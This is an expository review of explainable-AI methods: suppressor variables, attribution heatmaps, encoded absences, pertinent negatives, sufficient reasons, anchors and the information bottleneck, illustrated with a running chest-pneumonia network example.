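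If the heart beats harder, both sensors pick up the change in noise and the subtraction removes it, so the output stays the same. In 2024 Haufe and colleagues used such cases to question the whole idea of a model "using" a feature. That seems too strong, because the model could not recover y without x₂. But "x₂ lowered the output" is true only if x₂ changes alone, which in this example would take something like a faulty sensor, so it is more accurate to say that x₂ corrects x₁.

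### Testing attribution methods with suppressors

In 2013 Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing the weights of a linear model with a measure of how each input varies with the output:

pattern of input j = Cov(x_j, output) / Var(output)

For the model x₁ − x₂, this gives 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, because the output no longer contains the noise.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested attribution methods on artificial data with known suppressors. It counted a feature as important only if the feature and the target were statistically dependent. Many popular methods performed poorly by this standard.

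In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) then derived the scores mathematically for a problem with two inputs. Gradients, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour near one input, all give the suppressor a non-zero score. The methods that give it zero all use the correlations between inputs. Conditional Shapley values use them too, but in the normally distributed example they give x₂ a score of (y − d)/4, which is zero only when the noise equals the signal.

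Deletion tests do not expose the problem. Removing x₂ raises the model's average squared error from zero to the variance of d. A test that rewards high scores for inputs whose removal harms predictions will therefore reward a high score for a suppressor.

Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. A method without this property, they say, cannot reliably help people check a model, make scientific discoveries or decide what to treat. For instance, an attribution score does not distinguish a hiring model that treats an applicant's sex as a sign of ability from one that uses it to remove the influence of sex from other inputs.

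The requirement makes sense for discovering what is associated with a disease, but it is too strict as a general test of importance. For example, if the two inputs of the XNOR function are fair coin tosses, neither is associated with the output on its own, although together they determine it. A method that met the requirement would have to give both inputs a score of zero.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with the same difficulty. The label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, and the inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. Only x₃ is meant to be a suppressor, but none of the three inputs is associated with the label on its own. The paper's method, PatternLocal, avoids the difficulty by working near one case at a time. Near a case in which s₂ is clearly positive, a higher s₁ makes a positive label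 more likely.

PatternLocal first fits a linear approximation to the model near the input. It then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output across the training data, giving more weight to cases near the input. Gjølbye and colleagues use this output instead of the true label because using the label would produce an explanation of the task rather than the model. On a benchmark of images with correlated noise, PatternLocal consistently did better than the other methods they tested.

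But their proof that x₃ scores zero uses correlations across the whole population. In a very small neighbourhood, the three inputs vary almost independently, so the method would return nearly the original weights, including the suppressor's. The neighbourhood has to be large enough to reveal the shared noise but small enough for a linear approximation to work.

### Watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs

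Suppressors are one reason a high score may not indicate an informative feature. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested another possible reason, that attribution methods may simply highlight whatever stands out in an image.

They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was evidence for "dog". In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal, but a network might still learn to subtract the watermark from the parts of the picture it covered. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starting points. The table shows how reliably the networks ranked a picture of one animal above a picture of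 the other, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Test data without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that networks trained on confounded data relied on the watermark, since they did much worse when it stopped being informative. If attribution scores reflected what a network had learned about the classes, the watermark should have scored much higher in these networks than in the others.

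Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of relevance propagation. They divided the average score of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever data the network had trained on. Across all networks, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2% or 3%. The highest ratios came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

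A second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, varied the brightness of whole images. Four of the five methods gave brightness a higher score in brighter images, whether or not brightness had been informative in training.

Part of the effect comes from the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its brightness, so a bright watermark tends to get high scores. The researchers repeated the watermark experiment with the colour scale inverted, so that zero meant white. The pictures looked the same as before, and the networks classified them about as well. However, the SHAP method and one version of relevance propagation now gave the watermark's area lower scores when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of training data.

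The study is good evidence that a bright patch on a heatmap does not prove a network learned a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the scores misdescribe the networks. The watermark may have changed the outputs even of networks trained without watermarks, since they did worse on watermarked pictures, and the researchers did not compare the scores with the change in each output. They also used only one type of network. Because they took absolute values of all the scores, the results do not show whether the signs would have distinguished a watermark that counted for "dog" from one that the network was subtracting.

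### Absence as evidence

So far, the inputs that lowered an output have been present in the case being explained. The absence of a feature can also raise an output. In the chest network, low oxygen raises the probability of pneumonia. But the input "normal oxygen" is zero for a patient with low oxygen, so with an all-zero baseline its score is zero, and the explanation leaves out the low oxygen.

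Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. Let x be the rest of an input and let C be 1 if some concept, such as a dog's snout, is present and 0 if it is not. A neuron encodes the absence of the concept, in the context of x, when

activation(x, C = 1) < activation(x, C = 0)

The definition is causal because it concerns the effect of adding the concept while leaving everything else unchanged. In the chest network, the pneumonia logit encodes the absence of normal oxygen. If normal oxygen were present, it would be a negatively relevant factor.

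To encode the absence of a concept, a neuron needs a negative weight from another neuron that detects the concept, and a source of positive activation that makes it active when the concept is missing. The positive activation can come from a constant, an average over the previous layer or a neuron that detects something else. Hesse and colleagues compare this with a model of motion detection in fruit flies, in which movement in one direction activates a neuron and movement in the opposite direction inhibits it.

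Standard attribution misses most encoded absences because it scores the parts of an image for the class the network chose. Images of that class usually do not contain the concept whose absence matters, so no pixels show that concept and can be scored for it. Searching for the images that most activate a neuron, another common technique, has the same limitation.

Hesse and colleagues propose computing the attribution for a class on images from other classes, where the missing concept may be present and will get a negative score. They also propose searching for the images that activate a neuron least. In a simple test, they trained a small network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 others. For the output "no green pixel" on an image without one, integrated gradients highlighted only the other pixels. When they explained the same output for an image with a green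 pixel, that pixel got a negative score.

They then tested three large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each channel in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the channel's least activating patches. The drop was statistically significant in all 512 of VGG19's channels and in 2,036 of the 2,048 channels in another network, ResNet-50.

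These counts are less surprising than they look. The researchers chose the patches for their low activations, and a channel's activation in these two networks is an average over the whole image, so the patches were likely to lower the average. The definition is also broad enough to cover almost any neuron with a negative weight.

The effect on ResNet-50's labels is more informative. For each correctly classified image, the researchers found the most important channel and pasted in the eight patches that activated it least. This changed the label in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another breed of dog also adds evidence for that breed. When the researchers ensured that no neuron's activation could rise, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. Suppression alone therefore changed relatively few labels, though more than twice as many as random patches did. It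 might have changed more if they had chosen patches for several channels instead of one.

Some channels seem to help tell similar classes apart. For example, patches showing Leonbergers, a dog breed, suppressed a channel that responds to Border Collies. Hesse and colleagues selected these examples by hand, so the examples illustrate a possible use of absences but not how common it is.

### Removing a shortcut that works in both directions

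Encoded absences matter when researchers try to stop a network from using a shortcut. In a public collection of skin photographs, colourful patches often appear beside benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by adding a patch to every benign training image but to none of the malignant ones.

A standard remedy adds a penalty during training whenever the patch gets a high attribution score for the correct class. Since only benign images had patches, this discouraged the network only from using the patch as evidence for "benign". The network could still use it as evidence against "malignant", which has the same effect on the probabilities when there are only two classes. The researchers therefore also penalised the patch's score for "malignant".

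| Training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy on malignant images with patches |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51% | 0% |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 77% | 17% |
| Penalty for both classes | 81% | 43% |

The first column averages the accuracy on benign and malignant images. The 81% for the double penalty matches the accuracy of a network trained without the shortcut, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias. The second column suggests that some of the bias remains. The network with both penalties recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 43% when a patch was added. Still, the comparison between the two penalties shows why it is not enough to explain only the logit of the correct class.

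### Pertinent negatives

The absence of a feature can also be part of the reason for a label. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrow the term "pertinent negative" from medicine for a feature whose absence is necessary for a classification. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no chills and is not coughing up phlegm, a doctor will probably diagnose flu, so those two absences are pertinent negatives. Pertinent positives are a minimal set of features that are present and would be enough for the same label.

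To find a pertinent negative, the method looks for a small addition δ to the input x that changes the label. It minimises

c × max(s₀ − s₁, −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

Here s₀ is the score of the original class after the addition, and s₁ is the highest score of any other class. The first term shrinks as s₁ rises relative to s₀, until s₁ exceeds s₀ by κ. The next two terms keep the addition small. The last term penalises additions that make the input unrealistic, using AE, a network trained to reconstruct typical inputs. The constants c, β and γ set the terms' relative weights. For a handwritten 3, the method found a short line at the top that would have turned the digit into a 5. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would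 change the output.

Pertinent negatives are easy to confuse with negatively relevant factors because both involve a feature that would lower the output. The chest network shows the difference:

| Patient | Probability of pneumonia | With the oxygen reading switched | Role of normal oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity, fever, normal oxygen | 0.62 | 0.88 | Present, and negatively relevant |
| Opacity, fever, low oxygen | 0.88 | 0.62 | Absent, which supports "pneumonia" but is not necessary for it |
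| Opacity, low oxygen | 0.73 | 0.38 | Absent, and a pertinent negative |

In Humphreys's terms, the first patient gets the label "pneumonia" despite normal oxygen, while the third gets it partly because normal oxygen is absent. For the second patient, adding normal oxygen would lower the probability without changing the label, so an absence can be encoded without being a pertinent negative.

Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives from negatively relevant features. They believe that someone who asks why an input belongs to a class wants the evidence for that class, which includes pertinent negatives. They consider negatively relevant features interesting but secondary. This view suits a question about the label better than one about the probability, which depends on the evidence both for and against the class.

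The method also requires a clear definition of "absent". In images of white digits on a black background, a black pixel can mean that nothing is there. Hesse and colleagues object that black pixels in a photograph may be meaningful, for example as part of a dark object. Counterfactual explanations have a related limitation. When Hesse and colleagues applied one to the green-pixel network, it correctly identified the green pixel as the difference between the classes, but it did not show whether the network used the pixel's presence as evidence for one class, its absence as evidence for the other, or both.

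## Grouping inputs that receive the same prediction

One can explain a prediction by naming the group the input belongs to and stating what the network does with that group, rather than scoring features one at a time. Salmon's model explains a recovery this way, and several machine learning methods work similarly. How a method forms its groups affects whether its explanations can mention a factor that counted against the output.

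### Homogeneous partitions and sufficient statistics

A statistic is any summary of data, such as the average of some measurements. It is sufficient for an outcome if someone who knows the summary would learn nothing more about the outcome from the full data. In symbols, a summary s of the input X is sufficient for an outcome Y when, for every input x,

P(Y | X = x) = P(Y | s(X) = s(x))

A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from any other sufficient statistic, so it discards as much information as possible while remaining sufficient. Every statistic partitions the inputs into cells, with two inputs in the same cell when the statistic has the same value for both. Räz proves that the partitions produced by minimal sufficient statistics are exactly Salmon's homogeneous partitions.

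One direction of the proof starts with a homogeneous partition and uses the cell an input belongs to as the statistic. This statistic is sufficient because all the inputs in a cell give Y the same probability. If two inputs have the same value of any other sufficient statistic, they must also give Y the same probability. They must therefore be in the same cell, since different cells have different probabilities. Any other sufficient statistic thus determines the cell, so the partition is minimal.

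Conversely, a minimal sufficient statistic groups inputs into cells. Once one knows an input's cell, no further fact about the input changes the probability of Y, so no factor can usefully divide a cell. The probability of Y must also differ from cell to cell. If two cells had the same probability, merging them would still give a sufficient statistic, but one could not recover the original cells from the merged one, so the original statistic would not have been minimal.

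The same idea has turned up in other fields. In 1998, while writing a thesis on a construction called "causal states", Shalizi learned from Salmon's 1984 book that Salmon had already described it.

Räz also notes that a sufficient statistic is rarely much smaller than the data unless the data come from the exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the normal and the binomial. For example, one needs only the number of heads to estimate a coin's bias from 1,000 tosses. But suppose that measurement errors follow a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal one. The minimal sufficient statistic for the true value is then the whole list of measurements sorted by size, so one can discard only the order in which they arrived.

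A neural network that classifies photographs will hardly ever give two of them exactly the same probability, so grouping them by prediction puts almost every photograph in its own cell. The partition then explains little, unless one accepts approximate groups or lets an input belong to a cell only to some degree.

### Eight cells or two

Even the chest network has this problem. Suppose that its probabilities are correct. Its three features have eight combinations, each with a different probability of pneumonia:

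| Input | Probability of pneumonia | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity, fever, low oxygen | 0.88 | Pneumonia |
| Opacity, low oxygen | 0.73 | Pneumonia |
| Opacity, fever, normal oxygen | 0.62 | Pneumonia |
| Fever, low oxygen | 0.50 | Pneumonia |
| Opacity, normal oxygen | 0.38 | No pneumonia |
| Low oxygen | 0.27 | No pneumonia |
| Fever, normal oxygen | 0.18 | No pneumonia |
| Normal oxygen | 0.08 | No pneumonia |

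If the explanandum is the probability, the homogeneous partition has eight cells and is no simpler than the network itself. If it is the label, there are only two cells, one for each label. (The table counts a probability of exactly 0.50 as enough for "pneumonia", following the definition of a decision by Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*.)

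Neither partition gives the oxygen reading a score. With eight cells, a reader can still compare the patient's cell with the one that differs only in oxygen, where the probability is 0.88 instead of 0.62. With two cells, both inputs are in the "pneumonia" cell, so the explanation doesn't show this difference.

Whether belonging to a cell counts for or against an outcome depends on how the cell's probability compares with the prior probability. If the eight combinations are equally common, the mean probability of pneumonia is 0.45, so belonging to the 0.62 cell is positively relevant, even though normal oxygen, one of the features that define the cell, is negatively relevant. On a ward where every patient has an opacity and a fever and half have normal oxygen, the mean would be 0.75, so belonging to the same cell would be negatively relevant.

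Räz's statement of Salmon's model and Shalizi's summary both leave out the prior. This does not matter if the reader knows how common each cell is, because the prior can then be calculated. Otherwise, a reader who learns that the patient is in the 0.62 cell cannot tell whether pneumonia is more or less probable for that patient than for patients in general.

### Sufficient reasons

Another way to explain a label is to find a few features that guarantee it. Shih and colleagues define a prime-implicant explanation as a minimal set of the input's features that, when held fixed, keeps the decision the same whatever values the other features take. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call this a sufficient reason.

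For the chest patient, the only sufficient reason for "pneumonia" is the opacity together with the fever. The network outputs "pneumonia" for every patient who has both, whatever their oxygen level, and neither feature alone guarantees that output. The explanation therefore omits normal oxygen.

Shih and colleagues give an example in which the explanation leaves out much more. Their classifier admits students to a university if its probability of admission is at least 0.5. One applicant has passed the entrance exam, has good grades and is applying for the first time, which this classifier counts in an applicant's favour, but has no work experience. The classifier admits this applicant because the probability is 0.61, but it would have been 0.997 with work experience. The only sufficient reason consists of the three points in the applicant's favour, so it doesn't show that the decision was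 fairly close.

Minimal sufficient reasons leave out opposing features in this way whenever a classifier is monotone, meaning that changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn a positive decision into a negative one. The chest network is monotone if we record "low oxygen" instead of "normal oxygen", since all three weights are then positive. Suppose a sufficient reason for a positive decision includes a feature with the value 0. If we stop holding that feature fixed, the decision stays positive whether the feature remains 0 or becomes 1. The other features in the reason therefore guarantee the decision without it, so the reason is not minimal. Shih and colleagues use this argument only for the shortest reasons, but it works for all minimal ones.

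The argument also applies to some classifiers that do not look monotone. Shih and colleagues trained one to recognise Republican members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. They describe it as not monotone, since a "no" on some issues is evidence of being a Republican. Recoding every vote as typical or untypical of Republicans makes it monotone, because it is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds a fixed amount of evidence for each vote. One Republican's classification has 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest of which contain nine votes. None of the 30 can include a vote that counted towards "Democrat".

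When a feature has more than two possible values, it can count against an output and still belong to the reason for it. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, use the example of a classifier that grades students. The score is

0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework

or the mark for an optional project if that is higher. All marks are out of 10, and a score of 9 earns an A. To find a sufficient reason, their algorithm frees one mark at a time and runs the classifier twice, once with all the free marks at their lowest values and once with them at their highest. If both runs give the same grade, so does everything in between, and the mark can stay free. A student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project gets an A because of the quiz and the exam. The homework drops out because a zero would still have left a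 score of 9.

Suppose the exam mark is 9.5. The score is 9.2, which is still an A, but without the homework it would be 8.7, so the sufficient reason includes the homework mark of 5. If the class average for homework is 8, that mark is negatively relevant relative to the average, because an average mark would have given a higher score. Finding a sufficient reason amounts to comparing each value with the worst possible one, so only the worst possible value is certain to be left out.

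### Classifiers that are not monotone

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls monotonicity the most important assumption behind computing explanations of this kind. Image classifiers are unlikely to satisfy it, since brightening a pixel may raise a class's score in one image and lower it in another.

Without monotonicity, a feature that lowered the probability can appear in a sufficient reason. Suppose that a larger chest network has learned that an opacity with low oxygen but no fever often means fluid from heart failure. It never outputs "pneumonia" without an opacity, and with one it gives these invented probabilities:

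| Patients with an opacity | Normal oxygen | Low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| No fever | 0.55 | 0.30 |

For the patient with an opacity, a fever and normal oxygen, the oxygen reading still lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.88 to 0.62. But the label now has two sufficient reasons: opacity with fever, and opacity with normal oxygen. The second is misleading as an explanation of this patient's label because readers will assume that the normal oxygen helped, even though the network does output "pneumonia" for everyone with an opacity and normal oxygen.

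Darwiche and Hirth's terminology offers some protection here. They say that a classifier made a decision "because" of certain features only if those features are the sole sufficient reason for the decision. In the original chest network, the patient gets "pneumonia" because of the opacity and the fever, but in the larger network no "because" statement is true. They also define "even if" statements. In the original network, a patient with an opacity, a fever and low oxygen would get "pneumonia" even if the oxygen were normal, because of the opacity and the fever. "Even if" is close to Humphreys's "despite", but it describes a change to the input. Darwiche and Hirth define no statement for a factor that is present and opposed the decision.

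Sufficient reasons are also hard to find in large networks. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that finding the smallest one is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Even approximating its size is hard. It is easier to find a minimal reason, meaning one from which no feature can be removed. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the standard approach, which repeatedly uses a verification program to check whether changing the features outside the reason, within a set distance of the input, could alter the output.

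Bassan and colleagues instead train a network to output a sufficient reason along with each prediction. Training penalizes the network if its prediction changes when the features outside the reason are replaced, and also penalizes long reasons. On images and text, this produced short reasons much faster than analysing a finished network did, with comparable accuracy.

They also distinguish three ways to treat the features outside the reason: set them to a baseline, draw them at random, or allow them any value in some range. The choice matters even for the chest network. With the all-zero baseline, the opacity alone is a sufficient reason for "pneumonia" because that baseline has low oxygen, but with a healthy person as the baseline, a sufficient reason must include both the opacity and the fever.

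*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) shows that known limits on which inputs can occur may also shorten a reason. If nobody ever had an opacity without a fever, an opacity alone would guarantee the prediction "pneumonia".

### Anchors

An anchor is a sufficient reason that allows exceptions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define it in *Anchors* as a rule that the input satisfies and under which the model gives the same prediction with high probability. They call this probability the rule's precision and set the threshold for it at 0.95. Among rules that meet the threshold, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, the share of inputs it applies to.

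For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a network classified as positive, the anchor consists of the words "not" and "bad". Either word alone would usually suggest a negative review, but together they almost guarantee a positive prediction. The anchor does not show that the effect of "bad" depends on the words that accompany it because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, a rule does not give each feature a number.

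The search for an anchor starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that raises precision most. If the eight chest inputs are equally common, the empty rule has a precision of 0.5 for "pneumonia". Adding either the opacity or the fever raises this to 0.75, and adding both raises it to 1. Adding only normal oxygen would lower it to 0.25, so the search would not add it.

When features are correlated, normal oxygen could be chosen. Suppose doctors X-ray patients with normal oxygen only when they are almost sure of pneumonia, so that 96% of those patients have both an opacity and a fever. If precision is measured on actual patients, "normal oxygen" is then an anchor for "pneumonia" by itself. This cannot happen if one sets the oxygen reading to normal and draws the other features from the whole population, because in a monotone classifier that change never makes "pneumonia" more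 common. This is the same choice as between conditional and interventional Shapley values, and the interventional version again seems right for deciding what counted for an output.

Because anchors allow exceptions, they do not divide inputs into separate groups. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) generated anchors for every input in several validation sets, using four types of model, including neural networks. In every case, some anchors with conflicting predictions overlapped, so an input could satisfy rules for two different labels. The models that predicted best tended to have the fewest conflicts. Exact sufficient reasons can also overlap, but only if they have the same label, because each one guarantees its label.

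A few exceptions can also matter in theory. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative for any kind of model. An anchor with lower precision may be uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size.

Still, anchors seem to work well for their intended purpose. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort when they were given anchors than when they were given linear explanations, which weight each feature. Someone who only wants to predict labels may not need to know about factors that failed to change them.

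### Texts and molecules

If all inputs have the same list of features, every label has a sufficient explanation, since the whole input is always sufficient. This is not true of texts or molecules, which vary in size. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, give the example of a review that consists of the word "great". It is positive, but "not great" is negative, so containing the word "great" does not guarantee a positive label. They prove that every input has a sufficient explanation if and only if no input is part of another input with a different label.

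In the example, the negatively relevant factor is the word "not", which the review does not contain. To guarantee the label, an explanation would have to state that the review contains "great" and does not contain "not", but a selection of the review's words cannot express that a word is absent. The chest network avoids this problem because it records absent features as zeros.

Weinbauer and colleagues found pairs in which one input is part of another with a different label in nine of the ten datasets they examined. For example, a molecule that causes mutations is part of a larger molecule that does not. The share of inputs that were part of a differently labelled input ranged from 0.23% in a set of protein sequences to 21% in a set of film reviews. The film reviews are a special case because that dataset includes phrases cut from longer sentences.

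A small share of conflicting inputs can require many labels to change. In a set of enzymes, only 2.2% of the inputs were part of another input with a different label, but removing every conflict would mean relabelling 82% of the set, because all enzymes linked by a chain of such relations must get the same label. In other datasets, sufficient explanations remain possible for most inputs. In a set of 4,333 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, relabelling 0.35% would remove every conflict.

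### Grouping inputs by what happens when one sets them

Salmon's partition groups inputs by how probable an outcome is among cases where they occur. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) call this the observational partition and also define a causal partition. Two images are in the same causal cell if the outcome would be equally probable whichever one someone produced without changing anything else.

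In their example, a hidden cause puts a vertical bar in an image and also makes some behaviour more likely. A horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely directly. Suppose that the behaviour has a probability of 0.1, plus 0.3 if there is a horizontal bar and 0.4 if the hidden cause is present, which it is half the time:

| Image | Probability when one observes the image | Probability when someone produces the image |
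|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Horizontal bar | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Vertical bar | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both bars | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The observational partition has four cells, but the causal partition has only two because drawing a vertical bar does not affect the hidden cause. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, except in rare cases, each causal cell consists of one or more whole observational cells. An experimenter therefore needs to test only one image from each observational cell.

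Exceptions can arise when two effects cancel exactly. If intensive care had fully offset the danger of asthma in the pneumonia records of Caruana and colleagues, patients with and without asthma would have had the same risk, even though asthma affected their risk.

For a network's output, the two partitions are the same, because nothing outside the input affects the output. The eight cells of the chest network are therefore also causal cells for its output. Changing the record does not affect the disease, so all eight records would belong to a single causal cell for the disease. Chalupka and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the outcome comes after the image. Räz describes statistical explanation, as he defines it, as "subcausal". That description fits explanations of the disease but seems too weak for explanations of a trained network's output.

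### Regions where a feature has a uniform effect

One can also group inputs by the effect of a single feature. A common way to show this effect is to vary the feature, hold the others fixed and average the results over many inputs. *Effector* (2024) describes how such averages can hide very different local behaviour. In the larger chest network, normal oxygen lowers the probability by 0.26 for patients with an opacity and a fever, and raises it by 0.25 for those with an opacity alone. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost zero, so oxygen appears to have no effect.

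Regional methods split the inputs until the effect within each region is roughly uniform. *REPID* (2022) plots a curve for each input showing how the output changes as one feature varies, then splits the inputs so that similar curves stay together. In the chest example, it would split the patients with an opacity by whether they have a fever, showing that fever reverses the effect of oxygen. An older method, VINE, clusters the curves first and then looks for features that describe each cluster. In a test with five clusters, two still mixed different effects. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) extends REPID's approach to interactions among several features and to other kinds of effect curve.

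Unlike in Salmon's cells, a feature can have a positive or negative sign within each of these regions. For example, normal oxygen lowers the predicted probability of "pneumonia" for inputs in the region with a fever and raises it for those in the region without one. Inputs in the same region may have very different predicted probabilities, as long as the feature changes them in the same way.

The number of regions needed depends on the scale. In the original chest network, normal oxygen always lowers the logit by the same amount, so one region is enough. Its effect on the probability varies, so a method that requires effects of equal size within each region would keep splitting. Someone who only wants to know whether normal oxygen counts against "pneumonia" could stop at one region, since the sign is the same for every patient.

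## Approximate groupings and the information bottleneck

An exact partition by prediction puts almost every photograph in its own cell. A coarser grouping is easier to understand but loses some information about the output. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) makes this trade-off explicit. Räz uses the method to connect Salmon's partitions with deep learning.

### Mutual information

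Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome Y:

H(Y) = −Σ_y P(y) log₂ P(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ_x Σ_y P(x, y) log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

H(Y|X) is the average entropy of Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information is zero if X and Y are independent and positive otherwise.

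Suppose again that the eight inputs of the chest network are equally common and that its probabilities are correct. Pneumonia then has an overall probability of 0.45 and an entropy of 0.99 bits. Knowing a patient's three features reduces the entropy to 0.77 bits on average, so the features carry 0.22 bits of information about pneumonia.

### Trading detail for prediction

Let T be the group to which an input is assigned. The information bottleneck chooses the assignment that minimises

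I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the amount of detail about the input that the group preserves. The second is the information that the group carries about the output, multiplied by a number β that sets how much this information is worth. The chest network shows how the best grouping changes with β:

| Grouping | I(X;T), in bits | I(T;Y), in bits | Best of the four when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
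| All inputs together | 0 | 0 | below 6.3 |
| Two groups, one for each label | 1 | 0.158 | 6.3 to 22 |
| Four pairs with neighbouring probabilities | 2 | 0.204 | 22 to 61 |
| Eight separate inputs | 3 | 0.220 | above 61 |

The two labels keep 72% of the information about pneumonia with a third of the detail.

In the table, every input belongs to exactly one group. Tishby and colleagues also allow an input to belong to several groups with different probabilities, and they call the result a soft partition. P(T|X) is the list of these probabilities for each input. They prove that the best assignment satisfies

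P(t|x) = [ P(t) / Z(x, β) ] × exp(−β D(x, t))

D(x, t) = Σ_y P(y|x) ln [ P(y|x) / P(y|t) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the group's probabilities for Y differ from the input's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. Z makes the probabilities for each input sum to one.

The two groups based on the labels have average probabilities of pneumonia of 0.68 and 0.23. If we keep those averages fixed and set β = 5, the formula assigns the patient with an opacity, a fever and normal oxygen to the first group with probability 0.85. For a borderline patient with a fever, low oxygen and a clear X-ray, that probability is only 0.63. With β = 20, the two probabilities rise to 0.999 and 0.89, so the partition is almost hard.

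At β = 0, the objective penalises detail and gives no weight to prediction, so all the inputs end up in one group. As β grows, that group splits, and then its parts split. Slonim and Tishby describe this as a cascade that produces a soft tree of clusters. The formula depends on an input only through its probabilities for Y, so two inputs from the same cell of Salmon's partition always get the same assignment. When β is very large, the groups approach Salmon's cells, which is why Räz can treat the bottleneck as a generalisation of minimal sufficient statistics.

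The choice of β also affects whether a grouping reveals a negatively relevant factor. A grouping with two groups hides the effect of normal oxygen, as the partition by label did. With four groups, the patient's group has an average probability of 0.56, and changing the oxygen reading to low would move the patient to a group with an average of 0.81.

### Whether networks compress their inputs

The bottleneck would be more than a tool for analysing outputs if networks formed such groupings by themselves during training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported evidence that they do in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes, and repeated this 50 times. The neurons used the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided that range into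 30 bins and recorded which bin each neuron's activity fell into.

Early in training, the hidden layers gained information about both the input and the correct class. In a second, longer phase, they lost information about the input while keeping the information about the class. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these phases fitting and compression, and suggested that compression helps explain why deep networks perform well on new data.

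Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) challenged this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reproduced both phases with tanh, but with the more common ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the hidden layers' information about the input rose throughout training.

They explain the difference between tanh and ReLU with a single neuron. When the weight of a tanh neuron is small, its activity stays near the middle of the curve, and it spreads over more bins as the weight grows. Once the weight is large, nearly every input pushes the activity close to −1 or 1, so only two bins are used and the estimate falls to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so activities above zero keep spreading out as the weight grows.

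More fundamentally, the true mutual information is infinite when inputs vary continuously and the network adds no noise. The bins make the estimate finite, but they are not part of the network. Saxe and colleagues describe networks that compute exactly the same function but have different estimates. They also found that generalisation and compression can each occur without the other. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did lose information about them, but while the network was still learning the task rather than in a later phase.

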